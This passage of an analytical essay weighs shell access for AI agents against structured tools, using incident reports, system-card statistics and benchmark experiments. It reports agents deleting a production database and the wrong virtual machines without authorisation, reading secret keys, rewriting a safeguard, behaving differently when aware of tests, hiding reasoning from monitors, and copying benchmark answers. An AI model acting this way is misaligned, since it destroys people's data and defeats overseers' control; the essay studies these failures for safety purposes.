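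Atlassian's precautions had tested the script but not its input. Colleagues had reviewed which interface the script called and how, but had not checked the identifiers. The test environment did not contain the real identifiers, so tests there could not reveal that they were wrong. The script then ran successfully on 30 real sites, but that run used correct identifiers collected before the misunderstanding.

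The script's speed also mattered. The deletions did not trigger Atlassian's monitoring because the script used a standard procedure. The first customer complained eight minutes after the script started, but Atlassian did not connect the complaint with the script until 08:53, almost an hour after the last deletion. At one site per minute, the script would have deleted about 75 sites by then. This estimate is rough, since fewer deletions might have delayed the first complaint.

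Backups limited the data loss to about five minutes, except in some databases that Atlassian first restored to an earlier point. Some customers still waited 14 days for their sites. Atlassian knew how to restore one site but had no method for restoring hundreds at once into storage that other customers were still using. Its first approach took about 70 steps. The script had also deleted contact details, and the support form rejected customers who could not enter the address of an existing site.

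Atlassian immediately blocked bulk site deletions. It also planned to introduce soft deletes everywhere, which keep deleted data recoverable for a set period. In a follow-up that November, it said it had reduced the number of services that can delete anything.

### A valid input that removed too much

On 28 February 2017, an Amazon engineer was investigating a slow billing system at S3, the company's online storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the engineer followed an established procedure and ran a command to remove a few servers, but entered one input incorrectly and removed more than intended, including some that ran the index of all objects stored in the region. Amazon had to completely restart the index and a second subsystem, which it had not done in its larger regions for many years, and recovery took more than four hours. Other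 Amazon services that relied on S3 also failed, and for two hours Amazon couldn't update its status page, which depended on S3 too.

AWS does not say what the faulty input was. It may have been a number or the name of a group of servers, and type checking probably would not have caught either. A field that takes whole numbers accepts both 5 and 500, and removing 500 servers may be routine in a larger system. Whether a removal is safe depends on how many servers the subsystem has at that moment and how many it needs.

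AWS therefore changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. Such a limit works whether the cause is a typing mistake, a badly quoted command or a deliberate but foolish decision.

### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its production database. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, reports that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at the hosting provider Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It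 found a token, which works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway's API a request with this content:

```
-d '{"query":"mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"3d2c42fb-...\") }"}'
```

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway's own account, reproduces the same command. The command uses `curl`, a program that sends web requests from the command line, so the agent almost certainly ran it in a shell. But the single quotes kept the shell from changing the request, and the API received exactly the identifier the agent had written. The request was for a structured action, `volumeDelete`, with a single field for the volume.

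The identifier was the right type but belonged to the wrong volume. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Its explanation may not be accurate, but the recorded request rules out a quoting mistake. A tool that accepted only staging volumes might have rejected the identifier, unless the two environments shared the volume, which the agent admitted it had not checked.

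Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Crane says Railway's tokens cannot be restricted at all. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace and a single project, which can be narrowed to one environment. This token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

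The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Railway's listed tokens differ in which systems they cover, and Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for a separate method meant for outside apps. A token for the staging environment should not have been able to delete a production volume. But a live service's web domains normally belong to production, so even a project token might have been able to delete the database as well as manage the domains.

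The deletion took nine seconds. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the API carried it out immediately. The volume's backups disappeared from view too, and Crane first had to restore a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of booking. Railway also kept off-site backups for disasters, and it eventually recovered the data. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that PocketOS had the data back two days later. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to API deletions too.

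Without a shell, the agent could not have run `curl` and would have needed another tool to send web requests. An agent with a shell, network access and a token can do anything the token permits. The advantage of a fixed set of tools is that it can leave out dangerous actions, which has nothing to do with quoting. If the set had included `volumeDelete`, the agent could have sent the same identifier through a typed field.

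Railway recommends that agents connect through its own server, which offers predefined tools and lets the user choose which projects the agent can access. An agent can still use one of these tools on the wrong target in those projects, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" seems too strong.

### Interpretation, choice and permission

The cases involve three kinds of fault. In a fault of interpretation, a component changes the meaning of a request before the action takes place. For example, when Cursor's agent wiped a C drive, it had written the path of an empty folder, but `rmdir` received the root of the drive. In a fault of choice, the request arrives as written but specifies the wrong target or action. In a fault of permission, the request can affect much more than the task requires. One incident can involve several of these faults, as PocketOS's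 did.

A disaster is of the first kind if it would not have happened had every value arrived exactly as written. In the C drive case, the agent would then have removed an empty folder. At PocketOS, the value did arrive as written, and the agent still deleted the database.

| Case | Problem with the value | Would a narrower type have rejected it? | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniSuper | Missing | Yes, if the field was required | Interpretation, through a default |
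| `systemd-tmpfiles` | Missing | Yes, if the field was required | Interpretation, through a default |
| Atlassian | Identifier of a site, not an app | Yes | Choice |
| Amazon S3 | Entered incorrectly, details unknown | Probably not | Wrong input, with no limit on its effect |
| PocketOS | Right type, wrong volume | Only if the type excluded production | Choice and permission |

A structured tool removes the shell's interpretation, but its author can add rules that are just as dangerous. If Ana's `delete_folder` treated a blank path as the working directory, the empty-variable problem would return even without a shell. The protection is complete only if each value has one meaning and a missing value causes an error.

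Types can also catch some wrong choices, as Atlassian's case shows, but only if the right and wrong values have different types. An app and a site can have different types, but two volumes, or two folders in the same project, normally share one. For those, the tool needs either other information, such as a volume's environment, or a limit on what it can do to any target.

Such limits often exist but cover only one route to an action. Google warned customers about deletions they had requested, but not about one its own system had scheduled. Railway's delay applied to the dashboard but not the API. Cursor recorded files its agent deleted with `delete_file`, but not the 200 GB that `rmdir` removed. An agent with a shell is especially likely to find an unprotected route, because it can call almost any interface it has credentials for.

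### The limits of five published cases

The five cases refute the claim that typed interfaces always prevent small errors from being amplified, but they don't show how often those interfaces fail. As with faulty scripts, only the failures become public, because nobody publishes a report when a typed field rejects a bad value.

The size of the damage is also a poor basis for comparison. Atlassian's API controlled the sites of many thousands of customers, while a shell on a laptop normally controls one person's files. However, UniSuper, Atlassian and PocketOS recovered most or all of their data, but the inscription photographs in Bengaluru are gone. That difference probably has more to do with backups than with the interface.

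Much of the evidence comes from companies with a reputation to protect. Google describes its incident as isolated, and Abdelwahab's post also promotes Railway's products for agents. The descriptions of what failed are still fairly credible because they include embarrassing gaps in the companies' own systems. However, AWS's report omits the input that caused the outage.

Only the PocketOS case involved an agent, and agents may make different mistakes from people, so we cannot estimate from these cases what share of agents' destructive actions are faults of interpretation. If most are faults of choice, replacing the shell would prevent only a small part of the damage, even if every structured tool worked perfectly.

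## How often agents take destructive actions

Incident reports show how agents destroy data but not how often, because calculating a rate would also require counting the deletions that go well, which nobody does. OpenAI publishes several rates in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Most of these rates measure bad decisions rather than commands with quoting errors, so they are limited evidence against free-form shell access.

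### Tests with conflicting edits

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) introduced a test of destructive actions, which OpenAI defines as those that delete or corrupt data. The company warned that a simple request such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead an agent to run `rm -rf` or `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes.

OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user edited files while the agent was working. Suppose Ana corrects a price in a file while her agent is working. The agent finds a change it didn't make and restores the old version, so Ana loses her correction. OpenAI therefore added a second model to the training, which played the user and made conflicting edits, and rewarded the coding model for leaving those edits alone. The test measures whether a model preserves edits like Ana's while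 it completes another task.

| Model | Score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90, later 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 |

The first five scores come from a copy of OpenAI's table on the website OwnYourAI, and the next two from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The rest, including the second score for GPT-5.5, come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

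If the score is the share of tasks without damage, failures fell from 34% to 10% and then rose to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its family. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi called this "a scary place to see performance going backwards". Part of the rise may be because OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful, whereas it trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting without such instructions. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of test tasks. If there were 100, the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be five tasks, which could easily be chance.

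OpenAI plants the conflicting edits in these tasks, so a failure rate of 17% does not mean that Ana would lose work in one in six of her own tasks. The tasks are also hard, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored only 0.44 for completing the task correctly without overwriting anything.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added a cleanup test in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long session while keeping the user's. GPT-5.5 scored 0.57 for preserving the user's work and 0.52 for a perfect result. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.08 and 0.01, worse than its predecessor, although it had done much better on the original test. A model can evidently learn to leave other people's edits alone during ordinary work and still destroy them during cleanup, which is when many of the reported deletions happened.

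Both tests mainly measure whether agents choose the wrong action. `git reset --hard` does exactly what the agent asked for, and a structured `revert_file` tool would discard Ana's correction just as completely.

### Simulated deployments

OpenAI also estimates how a new model would behave in ordinary use. For GPT-5.6, it took records of its own employees' coding sessions, cut each one off at a fixed point, and had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue from there. Another model, with access to a copy of the code, simulated the tools' responses, so neither agent could damage a real system.

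A monitor then graded the result from 0 to 4. Severity 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without approval, disabling monitoring systems and uploading private data to unapproved services. Severity 4 is behaviour that is part of a broader plan against the user's interests, and OpenAI did not observe it in GPT-5.6 Sol.

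GPT-5.6 Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real internal use, though it described the absolute rates as low. In one internal case, an employee authorised the model to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The model could not find those names where it looked, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running there and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work may have been lost. The shell did not cause this error, since a `delete_vm(name)` tool would also have accepted the wrong names.

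OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026, later extended to GPT-6 Sol) gives exact counts for a newer version of the simulation. Each row compares two models on the same tasks.

| New model | Tasks | Flags at severity 3 or above, new model | Same, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 50,319 | 42 (0.083%) | 66 (0.131%) |

The difference in the first row is far too large to be chance, and the difference in the second row probably is as well. So severe misbehaviour rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and fell with GPT-6. The counts don't show whether GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.5, because OpenAI compared each new model only with the generation just before it. It also increased the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11 between the two comparisons.

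These rates don't measure data loss. OpenAI published four examples of severity-3 behaviour by GPT-6 Astra, and none involved deleting anything. In one, the agent took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that blocked a deployment. Flags for credential searches became more frequent with GPT-6 Astra, a worrying exception because the agent at PocketOS used a token it had found to delete the database.

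Each figure also covers only one turn, meaning everything the agent does in response to one message. Ana might send her agent twenty messages in an afternoon, and it could go wrong on any of them.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model may behave better when it suspects a test. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is reassuring, but OpenAI could exclude only the tasks in which the models wrote down their suspicions. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* goes further and argues that the published tests cannot rule out a model that only pretends to be well behaved.

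The monitor is a second weak point because it relies largely on a model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, which may partly explain why Astra was flagged less often. This probably matters least for large deletions, since, according to OpenAI, a monitor that sees only the actions would catch many kinds of highly destructive behaviour.

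OpenAI measured destructive actions separately in simulated office work, with applications for email, messaging, project management and sales. The tasks included ambiguous instructions and items that looked alike. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of these tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.4%, and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. With a written policy on when to ask the user first, which users get by default, the rate was 0.0% for all four models.

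A result of 0.0% does not prove that the risk is gone. If OpenAI saw no destructive actions in 500 tasks, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The destructive actions behind the 2.9% result were almost certainly wrong choices, because the agents were working in ordinary applications, where there is normally no command string to misquote.

### Slips that a monitor cannot see

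Suppose Ana's agent tries to delete `build` but writes a command that the shell turns into `rm -rf /*`. Its reasoning mentions only the build folder, so a monitor reading it finds nothing wrong. The agent might notice the damage afterwards, as the one on the C drive did, but in OpenAI's simulation it could do so only if a tool response showed the damage. The simulating model can run code in a reconstructed workspace, but if it only predicts what a command would print, it has to work out the shell's expansions itself. It could easily make the same mistake as the agent and report that the build folder is gone.

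The simulations therefore probably undercount slips, and OpenAI's figures do not show what share of destructive actions are slips. OpenAI's response to the GPT-5.6 deletions suggests that the company takes slips seriously. Daily News lists three fixes: an instruction to Codex not to reuse system environment variables, stronger automatic checks on risky deletion commands, and further safety training. The first directly addresses the `$HOME` mistake.

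*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, describes an analysis of the model's internal workings. Patterns associated with being peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while patterns associated with frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. This evidence is most relevant to bad decisions, though an agent that deliberates longer might also catch slips such as a misplaced quotation mark.

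A company could separate the two kinds of error by comparing the command string the agent wrote with the arguments `rm` received. If the string names the right folder but the arguments do not, the shell changed the target. Harnesses already record the string, and Linux can be set to record the arguments of every program it starts.

### Faults in scripts written by people

Far more data exist on shell code written by people. For *Bash in the Wild*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2022) collected 1,352,768 bash scripts from public GitHub projects and checked them with ShellCheck, which found at least one problem more serious than style in 80.9% of them. Even in the 1,000 most popular shell projects, the figure was 53.5%.

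Two of the mistakes on Ana's toy disk were the most common problems. 21.5% of the scripts had a `cd` command with no check for failure, and 20.9% had missing quotation marks that let the shell split a value at its spaces. Only 38.1% of the scripts use `cd`, so more than half of those leave it unchecked somewhere. `rm` appears in 33.1%. Dong and colleagues also examined 200 corrections programmers had made to their scripts and found that quoting and the handling of files and paths were the most common sources of error.

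These numbers count scripts that contain a suspicious line, whether or not the line has ever destroyed anything. An unchecked `cd` is dangerous before `rm -rf *` but harmless before a command that lists files. The study does not report how often the dangerous combination occurs. In a much smaller study, which *DRIVE* (2022) summarises, Mazurak and colleagues found bugs of varying severity in 20 of 49 bash scripts.

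If four fifths of scripts contain a possible fault and disasters are rare, most faults must never receive the input that would trigger them. The same is probably true of agents' commands. The scripts don't show whether agents write better or worse shell code than people, because the system cards count harmful behaviour per task instead of flaws per script. But models presumably learned to write shell commands partly from public code like this, so they probably reproduce some of its faults.

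### What incident databases count

A simple yearly count of entries in an incident database can overstate the number of AI failures, because some entries don't describe a failure. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that draws on news articles and covers both incidents, in which AI caused harm, and hazards, in which it could have. One OECD entry, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), is about the release of a model. Its AI-generated summary describes the model's hacking abilities, but according to the accompanying explanation, the deployment had caused no reported harm.

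Totals also depend on how editors group events. The seven reports of a badly quoted `rmdir` on Cursor's forum could become seven entries, one, or none if no journalist wrote about them. A rising total could mean that agents are making more mistakes, that more people are using them, or that victims are more likely to post about their losses since a well-known investor did. Incident databases can show that a type of failure happens and help explain it, but dividing their totals by an estimated number of users would produce a rate that looks more precise than it is.

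### How use, error rates and reach combine

The expected loss from agents' deletions is the product of three numbers:

expected loss = number of deletions × chance of a slip × loss per slip

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose every agent user has a disk like Ana's, and each slip destroys a home folder of 5,000 files. In the second year, agents slip a fifth as often per deletion but carry out twenty times as many deletions.

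| | Deletions | Chance of a slip | Slips | Files lost per slip | Expected loss in files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Year 2 | 200 million | 1 in 500,000 | 400 | 5,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Year 2, agents confined to the project | 200 million | 1 in 500,000 | 400 | 500 | 200,000 |

The error rate falls by 80%, but the number of disasters quadruples. If Ana's agent makes 2,500 deletions a year, her chance of losing the home folder falls from about 2.5% to 0.5%. A company with 1,000 programmers like her should still expect about five such losses in the second year. So a developer can truthfully report that its agents have become more reliable while the press reports more lost disks. In OpenAI's real figures, GPT-6 Astra received fewer than half as many severe flags as GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, but the total would return to its earlier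 level if people gave agents a little more than twice as much work.

Confining agents to the project folder limits the loss from each slip to the 500 files there. This reduces the expected loss by 90% without making slips any less likely. To get the same reduction from accuracy alone, the chance of a slip would have to fall to 1 in 5 million. Backups also reduce the loss per slip, as long as the agent cannot delete them.

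The formula so far covers only slips, but agents also make wrong choices. Suppose the second year includes 1,200 wrong choices in addition to the 400 slips. The benefit of replacing the shell then depends heavily on how many files a wrong choice destroys. It might destroy only a source folder of 300 files inside the project, or 5,000 files elsewhere, as a slip does.

| Expected loss in files | Wrong choices cost 300 | Wrong choices cost 5,000 |
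|---|---|---|
| Shell without limits | 2,360,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Structured tools that prevent every slip | 360,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Shell confined to the project | 560,000 | At most 800,000 |
| Both measures | 360,000 | At most 600,000 |

In both columns, only a quarter of the errors are slips. In the first column, slips cause about 85% of the loss because amplification greatly increases the damage from each one, but structured tools prevent nearly all of that loss. In the second, structured tools prevent only a quarter of the loss, while confinement prevents at least 90%. Cursor's agents emptied whole drives through slips, which resembles the first column, but the agent at PocketOS chose to delete a production database.

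## Experiments on what agents lose or gain without a shell

Removing an agent's shell would prevent misquoted paths and similar errors in how commands are interpreted, but it might also keep the agent from finishing its work. Researchers have studied this by giving the same models the same tasks with different tools. In many of these experiments, they added structured tools to a shell or replaced the shell with another way to run code. They removed free-form code altogether in only a few, and in those the agents did clearly worse.

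### From special commands to bash alone

In 2024 the coding harness SWE-agent gave models special commands for searching, viewing and editing files. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) reports that these commands raised SWE-agent's score on SWE-bench by 10.7 percentage points over a plain shell. CodeAct, another 2024 project, had models act by writing Python code instead of filling in fixed-format tool calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gave up to 20% higher task success with 30% fewer turns on tasks that need several tools. SWE-agent's result supports giving agents structured commands, but its models kept their shell, so the result does not show that an agent can do without one.

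In 2025 SWE-agent's developers released mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines whose only tool is bash. This bash-only agent did surprisingly well. *SWE-ABS* (2026) lists the scores of bash-only agents at the end of 2025, when Claude 4.5 Opus led by resolving 74.4% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Stricter tests cut its score to 58.0% but hardly changed the order of the models.

The benefit of special tools also seems to have shrunk as models improved. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores for the same models in different harnesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of the issues with mini-SWE-agent and 63.2% with SWE-agent's tools. The newer Gemini 3 Pro solved 74.2% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.2% with its developer's harness. These comparisons are rough because the settings sometimes differed.

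Agents with only bash still do well. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark of 642 tasks published in October, tested three models in mini-SWE-agent, which provides only bash, and in two other harnesses, Pi and OpenCode. With bash alone, GLM-5.3 solved 95.6% of the tasks, Kimi K3 97.5% and Inkling 89.9%. Neither of the other harnesses raised any model's score by more than 1.7 points. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a better interface to improve them, but on the 51 hardest tasks bash alone was also close to the best result for each model.

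Leaderboards can't settle how much the interface matters, because most models appear on them with only one interface. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) examined 168 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that 93 of the 111 models appeared in a single harness. It also found that the task-by-task records for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's run with mini-SWE-agent were broken, so the ten-point gap above is hard to check. Controlled experiments that change only the tools provide better evidence.

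### Six interfaces for the same bug fixes

Researchers at Microsoft and two universities ran one of the largest such experiments. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, had three models attempt 65 software issues ten times each through six interfaces, which makes 11,700 runs. The baseline was a bash-only agent. Four interfaces kept bash and added something to it:

- file tools for searching, viewing, replacing text and creating files
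- a search assistant that takes questions in plain English
- a tool for recording hypotheses
- a scratchpad for notes

The sixth interface removed bash and had the model write Python instead. Xu and colleagues designed all the additions to do only things an agent could already do in bash, so any difference should come from the form of the tools rather than from new abilities.

Each model solved about the same share of issues with all six interfaces. The search assistant led agents to more of the relevant files but also more irrelevant ones. The two note-taking tools changed little. The file tools and Python had larger effects on reliability and cost.

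| | Qwen3Coder-30B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine attempts all succeed, bash only | 2.0% | 26.6% | 25.2% |
| Same, bash plus file tools | 9.4% | 28.0% | 28.3% |
| Same, Python only | 0.2% | 24.9% | 25.2% |
| Change in input tokens from adding file tools | −32% | +20% | +20% |
| Change in steps from using Python only | −40% | −28% | −31% |

The first three rows show how often a model would solve the same issue nine times in a row. If it solved an issue in *c* of its ten attempts, its score for that issue is the share of all possible groups of nine attempts that contain only successes:

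pass^9 = C(*c*, 9) / C(10, 9)

This gives 1 for ten successes, 0.1 for nine and 0 for anything less, so the score depends almost entirely on issues the model solved every time. Xu and colleagues report that file tools improved consistency by up to 4.7 times. That figure is for Qwen, the weakest model, which went from about one reliably solved issue to six out of 65. When they ran 30 attempts per issue instead of ten, the improvement was still clear, at about 3.2 times, but for the two stronger models the gain was only one or two issues.

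With bash alone, Qwen made 3.11 errors per run in dealing with its environment, compared with 0.35 for Kimi and 0.54 for Sonnet. File tools cut Qwen's malformed commands from 0.96 per run to 0.01 and its broken edits from 1.64 to 0.19. But errors from using a tool on the wrong target, such as a path that didn't exist, rose from 0.52 to 0.97. Xu and colleagues suggest that the structured tools checked their inputs more strictly, exposing mistakes that bash would have let pass.

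If so, the increase is good, because a visible error is much safer than silently deleting the wrong folder. However, the categories seem to cover only mistakes that caused a visible failure, so such a tally could miss most of the damage in a case like that of Cursor's D drive.

Python saved steps because a model could combine several operations in one block of code. The paper's headline figures are 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens, but its step counts for the three models work out to 28% to 40% fewer steps. The real reduction may be smaller, because another table in the paper gives lower step counts for the bash-only agents.

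### Code execution as the only tool

Yang and colleagues tested two commercial agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent worked with three sets of tools: its normal tools, bash without any file-editing tools, and a single tool called `execute_code`, which ran Python and bash code and kept its variables between calls. The tasks were 100 software issues from SWE-bench and 93 computing tasks, such as processing data or training a small model. Each agent attempted every task three times with each set of tools, for a total of nearly 3,500 runs.

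The following table compares the agents that had only `execute_code` with the cheaper of the two alternatives, which was bash for the computing tasks and the normal tool set for the software issues.

| Tasks | Agent | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Computing | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7%, could be chance |
| Software issues | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4%, could be chance |
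| Software issues | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

Chance could explain each of the differences in success. In 74% to 95% of tasks, depending on the agent and the type of task, all nine attempts had the same outcome regardless of the tools. Yang and colleagues conclude that the interface affects the price of an answer but not whether the agent finds it.

The costs differ because Claude had to write a whole script to change a file through `execute_code`, where it would normally make a short call to its Edit tool. This increased its output by 40%. Most of the extra total cost came from issues that it failed to solve with any interface. On issues that it usually solved under all three conditions, the cost gap fell from 14.4% to 4.1%.

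Codex combined several lookups in one script and printed only what it needed. Its longest outputs shrank from about 40,000 characters to 17,000. The Codex results are a little less certain because it has no setting that turns off its file-editing tool. Yang and colleagues had to ask the model not to use the tool, and according to the logs, it nearly always complied.

### Do the two studies disagree?

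Xu and colleagues found Python cheaper than bash for all three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Yang and colleagues found that code execution may make Claude more expensive on the same kind of task. The two findings are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Xu's bash-only Sonnet often rewrote the same file several times before testing it, and Python reduced that waste. Yang's Claude Code had a dedicated editing tool. So editing a file with a script probably costs less than rewriting it in the shell, but more than using an editing tool.

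The studies also differ on structured tools. In Xu's study, adding file tools increased Sonnet's input by 20%, whereas in Yang's, Claude Code was cheaper with its normal tools than with bash. This is probably because the studies changed different tools. Yang's bash condition kept Claude's tools for reading and searching files, so the comparison mostly measures the value of editing tools. Xu's file tools also covered searching and viewing, and tools for those tasks tend to break up work that a strong model would do in one line of bash.

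Neither study measures what Ana's agent would lose if it could no longer run free-form code. `execute_code` runs bash, and Python can start any program, including a shell. Xu and colleagues examined 100 of the Python actions and found that 97 were things bash-only agents also do.

### What happens when the shell is gone

Two company studies removed the shell. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on two sets of office work. Most of these researchers work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot Studio, an agent-building product that runs on a shell-based harness, and they thank the Copilot Studio team for its support.

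TheAgentCompany simulates a software company with a chat system, file storage, code hosting and project management. It had no structured tools for models, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60 for its 174 tasks. APEX-Agents contains 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and already had 20 structured tools. In one condition, the model could write a Python program restricted to calling these tools. The table shows the average score, which includes partial credit, and the cost per task.

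| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured tools only | 44.9%, $1.20 | 45.3%, $0.66 | 41.1%, $0.73 | 39.8%, $0.52 |
| Programs that call the tools | 52.9%, $0.64 | 45.1%, $0.54 | 40.1%, $0.61 | 37.8%, $0.48 |
| Bash plus the tools | 67.2%, $0.55 | 66.3%, $0.60 | 47.2%, $0.60 | 45.5%, $0.42 |
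| Bash only | 69.4%, $0.37 | 67.1%, $0.56 | 48.5%, $0.48 | 44.6%, $0.40 |

This design tests the effect of adding structured tools separately from the effect of removing bash. Adding structured tools to bash did not measurably change the score, but removing bash from agents that had both lowered their scores by 24.1 points on TheAgentCompany and 5.9 on APEX-Agents. An agent with a good set of structured tools can therefore still depend heavily on its shell. In a fifth condition, agents with bash could save tools they had written and reuse them in later tasks, and this did not measurably raise their scores either.

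The loss was largest in software engineering and very small in corporate law, where agents mainly read and write documents. The 60 tools did not cover everything a shell could reach, so a company that spent longer developing its tools might lose less.

ServiceNow, which sells software for managing IT services and other office processes, found a larger gap. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) tested four models on 729 tasks in three systems, including ServiceNow's own product. One type of agent could run commands and write scripts in a terminal. Another had only ready-made structured tools, which the researchers took from public projects and did not improve. A third worked through a web browser and succeeded about as often as the terminal agent, but usually cost much more.

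The public tools had large gaps. For example, the 83 tools for ServiceNow included none for ordering from a catalogue or reading a chart. Such gaps made 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks impossible to complete with the public tools. Bechard and colleagues therefore also report results for the 444 tasks that every type of agent could in principle do.

| Model | All 729 tasks, tools | All 729 tasks, terminal | 444 feasible tasks, tools | 444 feasible tasks, terminal |
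|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% | 72.7% | 51.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 78.7% | 60.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8% | 73.5% | 59.9% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 77.5% | 56.8% | 78.3% |

The average gap was about 39 points on all tasks and 19 on the feasible ones, so missing tools account for roughly half of it. Much of the rest came from missing fields, since a tool that creates an incident report, for example, might accept a handful when the underlying system accepts dozens.

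Bechard and colleagues then gave the agents a single general tool, `api_call`, that could send any request to the system. With it, the agents closed nearly the whole gap without a terminal. This may be the most useful result for anyone who wants to avoid a shell, since no shell interprets the request. But an agent could still use the tool to send a request like the `volumeDelete` at PocketOS.

The following table sorts the main comparisons by whether the agent could still run code of its own.

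| Comparison | What changed | Free-form code afterwards? | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, 2024 | Special commands added to a shell | Yes | +10.7 points |
| Xu and colleagues | File tools added to bash | Yes | Similar, but more consistent |
| Xu and colleagues | Python instead of bash | Yes | Similar |
| Yang and colleagues | `execute_code` instead of all other tools | Yes | No clear change |
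| Mak and colleagues | Structured tools added to bash | Yes | No clear change |
| Mak and colleagues | Bash removed, structured tools kept | No | −24.1 and −5.9 points |
| Bechard and colleagues | Ready-made tools instead of a terminal | Not intended | −35 to −40 points |

The last row is marked "not intended" because some agents found a way around the restriction. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent with structured tools used one of those tools to create a script on the server, then ran it to get data that no tool provided. Agents with a shell also took shortcuts while Mak and colleagues were developing their tests. Some copied the answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, and others read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking them. The team blocked both routes before the final runs.

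### One task done both ways

Suppose Ana wants to know which of the 300 files in her `src` folder are exact copies of each other. With a shell on Linux, her agent can find out in one line:

```
find src -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | sort | uniq -w64 -D
```

`find` lists the files, and `sha256sum` computes a 64-character fingerprint of each. `sort` puts equal fingerprints next to each other, and `uniq` prints only the repeated ones. The model writes about 60 characters and gets back a few lines of output.

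Now suppose the agent has only two structured tools, `list_folder` and `read_file`. It has to list the folder, read all 300 files and compare them itself. If each file is 1,000 tokens long, that is 300,000 tokens. The model also receives the whole history again at every step, so if it reads one file per step, it receives 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 300,000 tokens of file text, or about 45 million.

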